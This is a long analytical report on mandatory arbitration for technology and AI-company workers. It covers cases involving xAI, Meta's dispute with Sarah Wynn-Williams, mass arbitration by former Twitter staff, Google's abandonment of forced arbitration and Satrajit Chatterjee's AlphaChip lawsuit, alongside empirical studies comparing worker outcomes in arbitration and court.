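Workers can also raise concerns publicly or through journalists. AIWI has documented six people who raised concerns about frontier AI and large technology companies under their own names, and 16 cases in which insiders did so anonymously. It found that over the past year, anonymous reports through journalists far outnumbered public ones. But readers of an anonymous account can't learn how the company would have answered it under oath.

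| Stage | What outsiders see in court | What outsiders see in arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| The worker files her claim | The complaint, with names, dates and alleged facts | Nothing, unless she or the company publishes it |
| The company asks for arbitration | Both sides' arguments, and often the contract | The same, but only if she sued first |
| The two sides exchange evidence | Little, apart from exhibits they attach to motions | Nothing |
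| Early rulings | The judge's orders and reasons | Nothing |
| Trial or hearing | Witnesses and exhibits in an open courtroom | Nothing, unless the arbitrator and both sides admit outsiders |
| Decision | The verdict or judgment | An entry in a provider's table, and sometimes an award without names |
| Settlement | The complaint, but seldom the terms | At most, an entry saying the case settled |
| Challenge to the decision | Briefs and a published ruling | The petition and usually the award, unless a judge seals them |

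The difference is largest at the start. Few lawsuits reach trial, so the main thing the public loses in practice is the complaint.

### The xAI finance executive's demand

An arbitration at xAI became public only because xAI sued its competitor OpenAI in federal court in September 2025, accusing it of poaching xAI staff to get trade secrets. The complaint mentioned an unnamed senior finance executive who had worked at xAI for three months and allegedly left as part of a "corrupt bargain" to use xAI's confidential information for OpenAI's benefit.

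OpenAI (2025) denied this in its answer, filed on 2 October. It wrote that the executive left because he would not take part in or tolerate unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, "as set forth in an arbitration demand he recently filed". It added that he had lacked the information and control he needed to do his job, and that he first contacted OpenAI several weeks after he left.

OpenAI had an interest in this version of events because it was defending itself, employed the man by then, and needed an innocent explanation for his move. It didn't attach the demand, and its answer doesn't identify the activity, the law that activity broke, xAI's response or the arbitrator.

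In Devin Kim's lawsuit against the same company, by contrast, anyone can read whom Kim says he warned, when, about which dangers, and what he says his boss replied. The finance executive's allegations could be more or less serious than Kim's, but the public has only one sentence about them, written by his new employer's lawyers. If xAI had left him out of its complaint, OpenAI would have had little reason to mention the demand.

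A worker usually can't make a company arbitrate without an arbitration agreement, so his demand also suggests that xAI has had such agreements with at least some of its staff, though it doesn't show that Kim signed one.

Investors may have the strongest claim to know more. A finance executive who alleges illegality could be talking about the company's accounts or about something unrelated to them. Companies must disclose material legal proceedings when they sell shares to the public, but they are the first to judge what is material, and one employee's claim often won't qualify.

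### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta's arbitration with Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former employee, was never very secret, but an arbitrator's order restricted what she could say. Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until the company fired her in August 2017. She alleges that her supervisor sexually harassed her and that Meta dismissed her while she was gathering evidence for an internal investigation. Meta has said it fired her for poor performance and "toxic behavior".

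After dismissing her, Meta gave her a severance agreement that sent disputes to arbitration. In it, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company. This non-disparagement term restricts her speech, while the arbitration clause determined who would enforce the restriction. News reports sometimes blur the distinction between the two terms, and *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) wrongly dates the promise to her first days at the company.

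Wynn-Williams and Meta describe the agreement differently, though both accounts could be accurate. Her complaint says she had to sign it to be reimbursed for more than $300,000 in business expenses and to keep health cover for herself and two young children. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

Meta applied for emergency relief in the arbitration on 7 March 2025, four days before Wynn-Williams's memoir, *Careless People*, went on sale. An emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing on 11 March. Wynn-Williams did not attend, and her lawyers say Meta had sent notice only to an old email address. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that her publisher, Macmillan, attended and argued that it was not bound by an agreement it had never signed.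 On 12 March Gowen ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and criticising Meta, and to retract earlier criticism as far as she could. He made no order against Macmillan.

Meta's communications director posted a link to the order on X the same day. A company that benefits from a private ruling can often publish it. The order barred Wynn-Williams from criticizing the company in response.

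The book became a bestseller, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in April 2025. The restrictions on her continued. *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), written by her own lawyers, gives the fullest account of them. When Gowen refused to lift the order, he suggested that it barred even informal talks with legislators, because they might repeat her allegations in public. A second arbitrator took over the case, and in 2026 Meta asked him to penalise her for appearing at events. He warned that she broke the order whenever she chose to attend an event where she should know that the book was on sale and that her presence would probably help sell it. That May, she sat on a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales and did not speak.

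According to the motion, Meta claims $50,000 in damages for each breach of the severance agreement, though press accounts often describe that sum as a fine for each breach of the order. For the events it first complained about, Meta sought $1,500 per breach of the order, plus legal fees and her income from those events.

In June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California. Meta said she was "trying to use the legal process to sell books" and that her memoir was "riddled with false claims" (Ortutay, 2026, *Former executive sues Meta over attempts to 'silence' her memoir, 'Careless People'*). Her main argument is that the arbitrator, Gowen, exceeded his powers, which is one of the few grounds for setting an award aside. American courts very rarely forbid speech before anyone has ruled on whether the law protects it. The First Amendment restrains the government, however, and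 an arbitrator is a private person, so her lawyers rely on the contract. The severance agreement adopted AAA rules that let an arbitrator grant the remedies a court could grant, and they argue that no court could lawfully have issued Gowen's order.

Meta argues that she agreed to all this. People can sign away some of their freedom to speak, and courts enforce such promises. Her lawyers reply that the order restricts more speech than she agreed to give up, because it leaves out the agreement's exception for good-faith professional opinions.

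She also relies on the Ending Forced Arbitration Act (EFAA), and the outcome may depend on when the dispute began. The Act covers only disputes that arose in or after March 2022 and after the worker agreed to arbitrate. If the dispute is about the alleged harassment, it arose by 2017 and the Act does not cover it. Her lawyers say it is about her recent disclosures, which describe that harassment. The Ninth Circuit's November 2026 ruling for the SpaceX engineers may help her, because it treated punishment for opposing harassment as part of a harassment dispute. But much of the book concerns other matters, such as Meta's dealings with China.

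A federal judge heard both sides in August 2026, and the arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October. In early December, Wilkins said Wynn-Williams was still under the order.

If the aim was to keep Sarah Wynn-Williams's allegations from the public, the arbitration failed. Her court filings quote the arbitrators' emails, so outsiders know more about this arbitration than about almost any other between a technology company and a worker. The arbitration may have a greater effect on other employees. Debra Katz, one of her lawyers, says in Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026) that everyone who signed an arbitration agreement with Meta is watching. Katz has an interest in saying this, but a Meta engineer with a mortgage and a similar severance agreement would be sensible to watch.

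### Legal limits on gag terms

Two laws limit the use of contracts to silence workers, and both grew out of the campaign against sexual harassment.

The Speak Out Act, a federal law enacted in December 2022, stops courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms in sexual harassment and assault disputes if the worker agreed to them before the dispute arose. It therefore covers agreements people sign on their first day, but not most settlements, which they sign after a dispute has arisen. Wynn-Williams signed during a dispute or just before one, depending on how a court defines the dispute. The Act does not help someone who wants to talk about an unsafe model.

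California's SB 331, the Silenced No More Act, bars employers from using separation agreements signed since January 2022 to stop departing workers from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination, and any other conduct the worker has reasonable cause to believe is illegal. A safety researcher could rely on SB 331 if her employer had broken SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, by ignoring its own published safety framework, but not if it had lawfully released a model she found frightening.

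SB 331 also restricts settlements. Once a worker has filed a lawsuit or an agency complaint about workplace harassment or discrimination, or about retaliation for reporting them, the settlement can keep the amount confidential but not the underlying facts. This restriction doesn't cover retaliation for a safety warning, and a private arbitration demand doesn't trigger it. Workers with discrimination claims under California law already have to complain to a state agency before suing, which probably closes most of that second gap for them.

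Wynn-Williams signed in 2017, too early for SB 331 to apply, so her lawyers argue duress and public policy. They also cite a July 2024 decision at the National Labor Relations Board against a milder non-disparagement term in another Meta separation agreement. Federal labour law doesn't protect supervisors, which is presumably why her complaint stresses that she could not hire people or approve budgets on her own judgment.

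### Should outsiders be able to see these cases?

People who want AI workers' cases heard in open court argue first that the public needs the warning. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees often see wrongdoing well before the public or the government does, and the government can hardly regulate what it doesn't know about. This is a good argument for letting workers report, but a weaker one for public trials, because retaliation suits come late. Kim lost his job in September 2025 and sued the following June, by which time any model he had warned about could have been replaced. A report to an agency would reach someone with power to act much sooner.

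The argument from precedent is stronger. SB 53 protects reports of a "specific and substantial" danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and nobody knows exactly how a judge will interpret those words. If every covered employee has to arbitrate, a judge may never rule on them. Arbitrators' awards bind nobody outside the case, and the next researcher's lawyer probably won't see them. Lawyers for both employees and companies would have almost no decided cases to rely on when advising whether a warning is protected.

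A public judgment may also deter other employers. A laboratory can easily afford to pay a fired researcher $1 million in private, but a published finding that it punished her for a true warning could drive away recruits and customers and damage regulators' trust in it. However, a complaint can harm a company, and a manager named in it, long before anyone tests the allegations, and a worker generally can't be sued for defamation over what she files in court. Some employers would pay to settle a weak claim just to avoid the publicity.

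Defenders of private hearings have particular reasons for wanting them at AI companies. The evidence in a safety dispute could include training methods that are very valuable to a competitor, or test results showing which questions get a model to give usable advice on biological weapons. Publishing such evidence could do more harm than the dismissal that led to the dispute.

Some workers would also prefer a private hearing, because a lawsuit can make public their performance reviews and perhaps their medical records, where future employers can find them. They could still choose arbitration after a dispute arose, if the company agreed, without having signed a mandatory clause years earlier.

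The usual reply to concerns about trade secrets is that courts can seal records. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a worker who sues over retaliation for reporting a suspected violation of the law use her employer's trade secrets in the case if she files them under seal. AI companies also sometimes choose to litigate over trade secrets in court. xAI sued both OpenAI and one of its own former engineers in open court over material it considers among its most valuable.

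Sealing has weaknesses, however. The company has to persuade a judge, who may know little about machine learning, that particular passages are dangerous or valuable. The worker's lawyer writes and files the complaint before the company can object, and a clerk can post the wrong version. A leak can cost a company money or, more seriously, release a method for making a pathogen, which nobody can recall. Arbitration reduces these risks but doesn't remove them, because the same documents still pass between law firms and an arbitrator who may work from home. Judges can also seal too much. When both sides want a document sealed, often as part of a settlement, nobody in the courtroom has much reason to object, and the public may lose evidence it could safely have seen.

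These concerns justify hiding technical details and some personal ones, but not the fact that a laboratory dismissed a researcher who had warned about biological misuse, what each side argued in general terms, or who won. An arbitrator could publish that much without revealing any prompts. The researcher's privacy is harder to protect, because leaving out her name would do little to hide her identity if only six people at the company did her job.

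## Do workers do worse in arbitration than in court?

A newly fired researcher probably cares more about winning her case than about who can watch it. Scholars have compared arbitration and court for about thirty years. Two accurate counts give opposite results because they leave out different cases. By one count, workers win 21% of arbitrations and 36% of federal trials. By the other, they win 19% of arbitrations and 1% of federal cases.

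### What the studies counted

Most of the arbitration data come from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), the largest provider, partly because California makes providers publish their cases. In an early study, published in 2003 in a journal run by the AAA, Theodore Eisenberg and Elizabeth Hill compared 261 AAA arbitrations from 1999 and 2000 with 1,430 federal discrimination trials. Workers won 36.4% of those trials and 57% of 145 state trials over other employment claims. Colvin notes in *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) that, in arbitration, workers who had negotiated their own contracts won more often than those who had signed the employer's standard procedure.

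Colvin's own study covers only procedures that employers wrote. Of 3,945 AAA cases that closed between 2003 and 2007, 1,213 ended in an award. Workers won 21.4% of those, even though Colvin counted a payment of any size as a win. He names no outside funder. In *Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, Colvin and Gough (2015) extended the data to 11 years and 2,802 awards. Estlund (2018) reports in *The Black Hole of Mandatory Arbitration* that workers won something in 19.1% of them.

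The U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the country's main business lobby, has paid a consulting firm for studies suggesting that workers do better in arbitration. The firm reported that workers won 32% of arbitrations and 11% of federal cases from 2014 to 2018. *Fairer, Faster, Better III* (Pham and Donovan, 2022) extended the data to 2021, covering 25,743 employment arbitrations at the AAA and JAMS and 167,198 federal lawsuits. About three-quarters of the arbitrations settled, and only 1,884 produced a clear winner.

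Two other studies compared arbitration and court directly. *Comparative Analysis of Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation* (Katz, Kochan and colleagues, 2023) compares every employment award the AAA issued in 2019 and 2020 with federal cases from the same years. The research foundation of the National Academy of Arbitrators funded the study. *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation* (Colvin and Gough, 2014) reports a survey of 1,256 lawyers who represent workers. The survey covered the last discrimination case each lawyer had taken to a decision in arbitration and the last in court. An endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association, funded it.

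The court figures beside Colvin's in the table come from Eisenberg and Hill, with awards in 2005 dollars. The awards listed from Katz and colleagues are for civil rights claims.

| Study and period | Win rate: arbitration | Win rate: court | Median award: arbitration | Median award: court | Time to decision: arbitration | Time to decision: court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colvin, 2003–07 | 21.4% | 36.4% | $36,500 | $176,426 | 362 days (mean) | 709 days (mean) |
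| Colvin and Gough, 2013 survey | 46% | 62% | $174,000 | $225,000 | – | – |
| Pham and Donovan, 2014–21 | 37.7% | 10.8% | $142,332 | $68,956 | 623 days (median) | 578 days (median) |
| Katz and colleagues, 2019–20, hearings and trials only | 31% | 40% | $39,000 | $406,000 | 14.8 months (median) | 31 months (median) |
| Katz and colleagues, 2019–20, all decisions | 19% | 1% | – | – | – | – |

The business lobby, the arbitrators and the trial lawyers each paid for a study whose main result suited them. But all three studies describe their methods in enough detail for a reader to see what causes most of the differences in their results.

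### Why the results conflict

Most federal employment cases settle. When a court does decide one, a judge usually rules before trial. In Katz and colleagues' data, 414 cases went to trial over two years, while judges decided 14,240 on motions. Arbitrators held 488 hearings and decided 323 cases on motions. Employers won every case decided on a motion, both in court and in arbitration. Court therefore looks better for workers than arbitration if a study counts only trials and hearings, which leaves out 97% of the court's decisions, but worse if the study also counts motions.

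Counting the motions also distorts the win rate. The Economic Policy Institute's *Misleading and biased research*, a critique of the Chamber's 2019 study, points to summary judgment, when an employer asks the judge to rule without a trial. If the employer wins, the study counts a loss for the worker. If the employer loses, the case commonly settles soon afterwards, often on good terms for the worker, and is left out of the win rate.

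Katz and colleagues tried to allow for this by treating such settlements as wins. They added these settlements, which they put at 8%, to the 1% of wins at trial, and concluded that the total of 9% was still far below the 19% in arbitration. But the 8% is a share of all federal cases filed, while the 1% and the 19% are shares of decided cases. About 72% of the federal cases and 80% of the arbitrations settled. As a share of everything filed, workers won roughly 4% of arbitrations at a hearing, and roughly 8% of federal cases at trial or through a settlement of this kind. A fair comparison would also include settlements reached after an arbitrator denied an employer's motion, but the study has no count of those.

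Win rates in arbitration and court can differ even if every claim has the same chance of winning in both. Suppose 100 workers take their claims to arbitration and another 100 take identical claims to court. In each group, 20 claims have an even chance of winning and 80 have none, and arbitrators, judges and juries would all agree on which are which.

The arbitrators hear all 100 claims, and ten workers win. In court, a judge dismisses 60 of the hopeless claims early, the other 40 claims go to trial, and again ten workers win. Now suppose that employers in court fear juries enough to settle 16 of the 20 good claims. They pay each worker half of what she could have won at trial, because she had an even chance of winning. The other four good claims go to trial, and two of those workers win.

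| | Arbitration | Court without settlements | Court with 16 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings or trials | 100 | 40 | 24 |
| Workers who win | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Win rate at hearings or trials | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Win rate in all decisions | 10% | 10% | 2% |

On average, workers do equally well in all three columns. The published win rates alone can't show whether arbitrators are harsher or kinder than juries.

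Estreicher, Heise and Sherwyn, in *Evaluating Employment Arbitration* (2018), argue that actual arbitration somewhat resembles the first column. Many employers require mediation first, which settles the stronger claims, and arbitrators seldom dismiss the weaker ones early. The second point is less persuasive than it was, because lawyers in the 2014 survey reported that one side had asked for summary judgment in almost half of their arbitrations. Even when neither side had asked for it, workers won less often in arbitration than in court.

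The gap in awards is harder to explain away, although the size of the claims probably accounts for part of it. Katz and colleagues found a median court award of $406,000 in civil rights cases and thought it oddly high, because the law caps damages for distress at $300,000 or less. They also found that courts awarded five times as much as arbitrators in wage cases, where the calculation leaves little room for discretion. They checked 25 wage awards by arbitrators and found none that was too low, which suggests that the claims in court were larger.

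The survey of lawyers allows a better comparison, since it covers one type of claim and compares each award with what the worker asked for. Workers who won in arbitration received on average 55% of what they asked for, compared with 82% in court. The mean award was $362,390 in arbitration and $676,688 in court. This gap is much wider than the one between the medians, so arbitrators evidently make fewer very large awards. However, the figures come from lawyers who dislike arbitration and were describing their own cases.

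Pham and Donovan found higher awards in arbitration than in court, but differences in workers' pay may explain some of that gap. The Economic Policy Institute pointed out that 21% of the workers in the Chamber's earlier arbitration sample earned more than $100,000, compared with 8% of wage earners generally, and that higher-paid workers lose more when they lose a job.

None of the recent court databases covers state courts, where an AI worker in California would often sue, as Devin Kim did. An older study of 117 California wrongful dismissal trials, which Colvin cites, found that workers won 59%, with a median award of $296,991. Those results are far better for workers than the federal figures, but they also leave out cases that ended before trial.

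### Do arbitrators favour their regular customers?

A large employer may face dozens of arbitrations, while most workers will never have more than one. An arbitrator who wants more work therefore has a reason to please the employer. Researchers call the advantage of regular users the repeat-player effect.

In Colvin's data, workers won 31.6% of cases against employers that appeared once and 16.9% against employers that appeared more than once. The gap may have causes other than arbitrator bias. A large employer can afford better lawyers and learns from each case how arbitration works. It may also treat its staff more fairly, or settle well-founded complaints internally, so that mostly weak ones reach an arbitrator.

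To examine bias more closely, Colvin separated out the repeat employers' cases in which the arbitrator heard more than one dispute involving the same company. Workers won 12.0% of those cases and 18.6% of the repeat employers' other cases. In a statistical model that accounted for the general advantage of repeat employers, a repeated pairing of arbitrator and employer lowered the odds of a worker winning by about 40%. Some arbitrators may favour companies that could hire them again, or companies may learn which arbitrators already favour them and keep choosing those arbitrators, but workers are equally badly off in either case.

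However, the model accounts for whether an employer had more than one case, but not how many. A company with 60 arbitrations is much more likely to meet the same arbitrator twice than a company with two, so the pairing effect may partly reflect the ordinary advantages of employers that arbitrate very often. Colvin also notes that the effect could be larger than it looks, because experienced lawyers for workers sometimes agree to reuse an arbitrator they trust, and those pairings should favour workers. The larger 2015 data set also showed a pairing effect. Estlund recounts that more than three dozen arbitrators told the New York Times they felt beholden to companies.

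Under OpenAI's agreement, both sides strike names from the list of arbitrators. A worker's lawyer can decide which names to strike by using the tables that California requires, which show the companies an arbitrator has ruled for. OpenAI's lawyers will still know more, because they can read the company's earlier awards in full.

### The claims that workers never file

Estlund, a law professor at New York University, thinks win rates don't measure the larger effect of arbitration clauses, which is that most workers bound by them give up their claims before filing anything.

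She estimated the number for 2016. Workers filed 2,879 employment cases with the AAA that year under procedures their employers had written. Surveys suggest that about half of all arbitration agreements name the AAA, and she put the total at 5,126. (Doubling the 2016 figure gives 5,758. Her total is double the average for 2012 to 2016, but the difference hardly affects the argument.)

She then estimated how many arbitrations to expect if workers with clauses filed claims as readily as workers without them. About 31,000 federal employment lawsuits began that year, or 26,300 after subtracting an estimated share for government employees. If the 44% of workers without clauses filed all of these, the other 56% should have filed about 33,500 arbitrations (26,300 × 56 ÷ 44). If workers with clauses instead filed 56% of the lawsuits, matching their share of the workforce, about 14,700 of those cases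 belonged in arbitration. About 28,400 cases were missing under the first assumption and 9,600 under the second.

Estlund then added 195,000 state lawsuits and 350,000 workers covered by group wage suits. That raised the estimate of missing claims to between 315,000 and 722,000, and meant that well under 2% of the expected claims entered arbitration.

The higher estimate depends heavily on the 350,000 figure, which assumes that 7,000 group suits covered 50 workers each. Without that figure, the same method gives between 119,000 and 277,000 missing claims. The state figure assumes that employment cases make up the same share of lawsuits as of verdicts, 3.3%. The true share of lawsuits is probably lower, because state courts handle many debt cases that almost never reach a verdict. But the state data also leave out California and several other jurisdictions, which lowers the estimate. Even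 Estlund's first and most cautious calculation, which ignores state courts, implies that workers never filed between 65% and 85% of the expected arbitrations.

Estlund acknowledges that not every missing case is an abandoned claim. Employers with arbitration clauses may break the law less often, or may resolve more complaints through mediation before anyone files. She doubts that mediation explains more than a fraction of the missing cases.

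The survey of lawyers supports her explanation. On average, they accepted 19% of potential clients who could go to court and 11% of those with an arbitration clause. They required about $58,000 in potential damages or settlement value to take a case. A senior AI researcher who has lost a large salary and unvested shares will easily pass that threshold, so the clause is less likely to leave her without a lawyer, while a data labeller with the same complaint might not find one.

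### What workers may gain from arbitration

The best argument for arbitration is that courts serve ordinary workers poorly. Most workers cannot pay a lawyer by the hour, and a lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will refuse a small claim even if it is strong. Fortune (2024) makes this case with figures from Katz and colleagues. Of the workers who won AAA arbitrations, 38% received less than $40,000, and few lawyers would go to court for that amount.

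A small award doesn't prove that the claim was small, since the arbitrator may have awarded much less than the worker asked for. Katz and colleagues replied that a quarter of the claims in Colvin's data were for $36,000 or less. Colvin drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same figure, since three-quarters of the claims were for more and the median was $106,151. Arbitration probably helps some workers with small claims, but they are a minority of those who use it.

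The case for arbitration is stronger on cost. In 97% of Colvin's cases the employer paid all the arbitration fees beyond a small filing fee, and those fees averaged $11,070 when a case went to an award. The American Arbitration Association now caps a worker's administrative fees at $350, and workers paid none in 1,747 cases in 2024, according to its *Employment Dispute Resolution 2024* (2025). Workers can pay more under other providers or private arrangements. In the lawyers' survey, the two sides split the arbitrator's fees in 17% of cases.

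Arbitration is usually faster too. The AAA reports a median of 16.6 months to an award in 2024, compared with 31.6 months to a federal trial. The AAA has a commercial interest in arbitration, but independent figures from earlier years show a similar gap. The Chamber's own 2022 study is an exception, finding a slightly longer median time in arbitration for workers who won. Pham and Donovan attribute this to the pandemic, when the number of arbitrations that ended in awards rose sharply.

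Katz and colleagues concluded that Congress should preserve arbitration but make sure it is voluntary and fair. Workers could then choose between arbitration, for its speed or low cost, and a jury trial after a dispute arose.

### The former Twitter workers against X

Employer-paid arbitration fees gave former Twitter workers unexpected leverage. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, soon began mass layoffs, and later renamed it X. Many former employees said the company owed them more severance pay. After it won a ruling in January 2023 that workers with arbitration agreements had to proceed individually, more than 2,000 brought arbitration cases.

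In what lawyers call mass arbitration, thousands of workers file claims individually, as a class action waiver requires, and the employer owes a separate set of fees for each. If opening a case costs $2,000, for example, the employer would owe $4 million for 2,000 cases before an arbitrator considered any of them. Glover (2023), in *Recent Developments in Mandatory Arbitration Warfare*, wrote that mass arbitration had put companies on the defensive, perhaps for the first time in decades.

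From 2023, former employees alleged in court that X was refusing to pay the arbitration provider's fees, which kept their cases from going ahead. Judges gave them limited help. *Former X Workers Can't Force Arbitration For Their Claims* (Freedman, 2025) reports that in February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to make X arbitrate the claims of several workers who said it had unlawfully stalled their cases. In *Frazier v. X Corp.* (2025), the federal appeals court in New York held that a judge could not use the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) to order the company to pay the fees. Meanwhile, on 28 March 2025, the day Musk announced that xAI had acquired X, the company asked a federal court to compel 32 other workers to arbitrate (PacerMonitor, 2025).

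To prevent this kind of stalling, California requires an employer that wrote the arbitration agreement to pay its arbitration fees within 30 days of the due date. If it doesn't, the worker can treat the agreement as broken and go to court. Ding Ding cited late payment of fees when she left her arbitration with Structure Therapeutics.

Employers argued that the FAA overrides this law. In *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court* (2025), the California Supreme Court disagreed, but it read the law more leniently than its wording suggests. Dane Hohenshelt had brought retaliation claims against Golden State Foods, which paid two arbitration bills late. The court held that an employer that pays late loses its right to arbitrate only if the delay was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. A company can probably stay in arbitration if it mislays an invoice, but probably not if it withholds thousands of fees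 as a tactic. Most other states have no such law.

X settled the arbitrations of more than 2,000 former employees in 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s X Corp Is Settling a $500 Million Lawsuit*, which credits the New York Times. Neither side has announced what the workers received. The news came in August, nearly three years after the layoffs began. That is longer than the median wait for a federal trial.

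The workers who went to court did no better. Their proposed class action had sought $500 million in severance pay. The two sides reported a tentative settlement that same month (Associated Press, *Former Twitter employees settle lawsuit where they claimed $500 million*, 2025). Two other former employees told the appeals court that, by October, the two people leading the case had hired new lawyers to pursue only their own claims (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Workers Cast Doubt on Class Deal in Severance Lawsuit*, 2025). The leaders then disavowed the settlement and dropped their appeal, saying that press coverage, and AI summaries of it, had wrongly led former colleagues to expect money (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Twitter Workers Disavow Tentative Settlement in Severance Row*, 2025).

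Arbitration therefore served the Twitter workers reasonably well, but largely because so many of them had similar claims. One fired safety researcher cannot put the same pressure on a company, which can easily afford a single set of fees. Mass arbitration is also uncommon in employment disputes. The American Arbitration Association's *Mass Arbitration in Transition* counts 269 new employment demands in mass arbitrations in 2025, in seven groups.

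### How far the findings apply to AI staff

No published study reports separate results for AI workers or for people who raised safety concerns. Technology companies accounted for 239 of the 4,061 individual employment cases that workers and employers filed with the AAA in 2024, but the figures don't separate AI companies from other technology companies. Under OpenAI's agreement, the two sides use JAMS when they can't agree on an arbitrator, so the AAA figures are unlikely to include its disputes.

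Higher-paid workers seem to do better in arbitration. Eisenberg and Hill found that higher-paid employees won more often in arbitration than in court, while lower-paid employees won less often. In Colvin's data, the win rate rose from 22.7% for workers earning under $100,000 to 42.9% for those earning over $250,000, although the higher figure comes from six wins in 14 cases. Some of the best early results came from executives who had negotiated their own contracts. An OpenAI researcher may earn as much as those executives did, but she agrees to a standard procedure that the company wrote.

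Two findings from the lawyers' survey probably matter more to her. The lawyers' ratings of the two forums differed most on the chance to collect information from the other side, which they rated 4.3 out of 7 in arbitration and 5.9 in court. In a retaliation claim, the company holds most of that information. The survey also found that 23% of settlements in arbitration exceeded $100,000, compared with 38% in state court and 43% in federal court. A company that won't face a jury or a public trial has less reason to offer her a large settlement.

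## What changed at technology companies that dropped the clauses?

Three large technology companies loosened their arbitration clauses between 2017 and 2019, before any law required them to. Microsoft and Facebook exempted only sexual harassment claims. Google at first did much the same, then stopped requiring employees to arbitrate anything. Google's record since then comes closest to testing what the public learns when people who build AI can sue in open court.

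### Microsoft and Facebook exempt harassment claims

Microsoft stopped requiring arbitration of sexual harassment claims in December 2017, as the #MeToo campaign against sexual harassment was spreading. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company wanted to support a federal bill against mandatory arbitration of these claims, and so should not impose it on its own employees (SiliconANGLE, 2017). He also said that silencing people had helped harassment continue (Morris, 2017, *Microsoft Changes Its Sexual Harassment Policies In the Wake of #MeToo*).

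Microsoft gave up very little when it waived mandatory arbitration of sexual harassment claims. Only a limited number of its contracts contained the requirement, and it had never enforced it, according to ABA Journal's *Microsoft backs bill barring mandatory arbitration of sex harassment claims*, so there are no earlier cases to compare with later ones. The waiver covered no other claims and would not have helped an engineer who said Microsoft had fired her over a safety warning. The company's support for a bill barring the practice probably mattered more, because the main business lobby, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, had not taken a position, according to World Economic Forum's *Microsoft just handed #MeToo a major victory* (2017). A later version of the bill became the Ending Forced Arbitration Act (EFAA).

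*Google Will No Longer Force Workers to Arbitrate in Discrimination Cases* (Meyer, 2019) reports that Facebook, now Meta, exempted harassment claims from mandatory arbitration in late 2018. Meta still arbitrates other disputes, including the retaliation claim that a New York judge sent to arbitration in 2025. The EFAA has given workers at every company a similar right to take sexual harassment claims to court since March 2022, so Microsoft's and Facebook's policies now add little.

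### Google drops the requirement for employees

In November 2018 about 20,000 Google workers walked out over how the company handled internal complaints. Google responded by letting employees take individual claims of sexual harassment or assault to court. Bloomberg Law's *Google Moves to End Forced Arbitration for All Worker Complaints* (2019) reported that some employees kept pressing for more. In February 2019 Google agreed that from 21 March it would no longer require employees to arbitrate any dispute with the company, though they could still choose to. ABA Journal's *Google ends mandatory arbitration of workplace disputes* reported that Google also dropped its class action waiver.

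Google's policy of dropping mandatory arbitration for employees covered disputes already in arbitration, but workers could not reopen cases they had settled (Teachout, 2019, *Google Drops Mandatory Arbitration Requirement for All Employees*). The ABA Journal reports that the policy left out some former employees. It applied to staff at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but not at other companies owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, such as the driverless car company Waymo (*Google to end forced arbitration for all worker disputes*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser).

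Contractors gained less than employees. The policy technically applied to temporary and contract workers, but Google did not make staffing companies change their own contracts, according to Disputing's *Tech Giant Google to End Mandatory Arbitration for Employees*. Someone hired through a staffing company to rate a chatbot's answers could sue Google, but might have to arbitrate against the staffing company, which is often the one she needs to sue over wages or dismissal.

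Google did not ask existing employees to sign new contracts, so people who joined before the change may still have an arbitration clause in theirs. They depend on Google's public promise not to enforce it. A court would probably hold the company to that promise.

Nothing public suggests that Google has reversed the policy, and its workers have continued to sue in open court. One sued in 2024, alleging that Google fired them for taking medical leave and asking to work remotely. In another case, workers who had protested against Google's cloud computing contract with Israel sued together. According to HR Dive, a federal judge dismissed some of their state-law claims but let them proceed with claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. Google's old terms would probably have required these workers to arbitrate separately.

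### The chip researcher's lawsuit

Satrajit Chatterjee joined Google's research division in late September 2018, less than six weeks before the walkout. Its employee contracts still contained arbitration clauses then, so he had probably signed one. When Google fired him in March 2022, the 2019 policy left him free to sue in a California state court, which he did on 6 May.

His job included judging whether Google could sell a new way of designing chips. The method, later called AlphaChip, decides where to place large components on a chip. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. Its developers posted a paper in April 2020 describing some of its layouts as "superhuman", and the journal *Nature* published a version in June 2021.

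In *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial*, Chatterjee (2023) alleges that his team's experiments contradicted the paper. He says commercial software was competitive with the new method, and simulated annealing, an optimisation technique from the 1980s, matched or beat it. According to the complaint, Google was then discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a chip-design software business he calls Company S. Chatterjee says he warned his superiors that overstating the method to Company S could be fraud, and that he also believed the paper could mislead Alphabet's shareholders.

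The complaint quotes internal emails at length, and some support Chatterjee's case more than others. In September 2020, Anna Goldie, one of the method's lead researchers, suggested telling Company S that the method had compared favourably overall with Company S's own software, and that Google did not want to turn it into a product yet. Chatterjee saw this as withholding bad results to win the deal. But Goldie expected Company S to infer from Google's lack of interest in a product that the method's advantage was not large, which fits poorly with a plan to deceive a customer. An email from a Google vice president two months later helps Chatterjee more. It referred to "a skeptical researcher rationally worried about the negative consequences of overselling", apparently meaning him.

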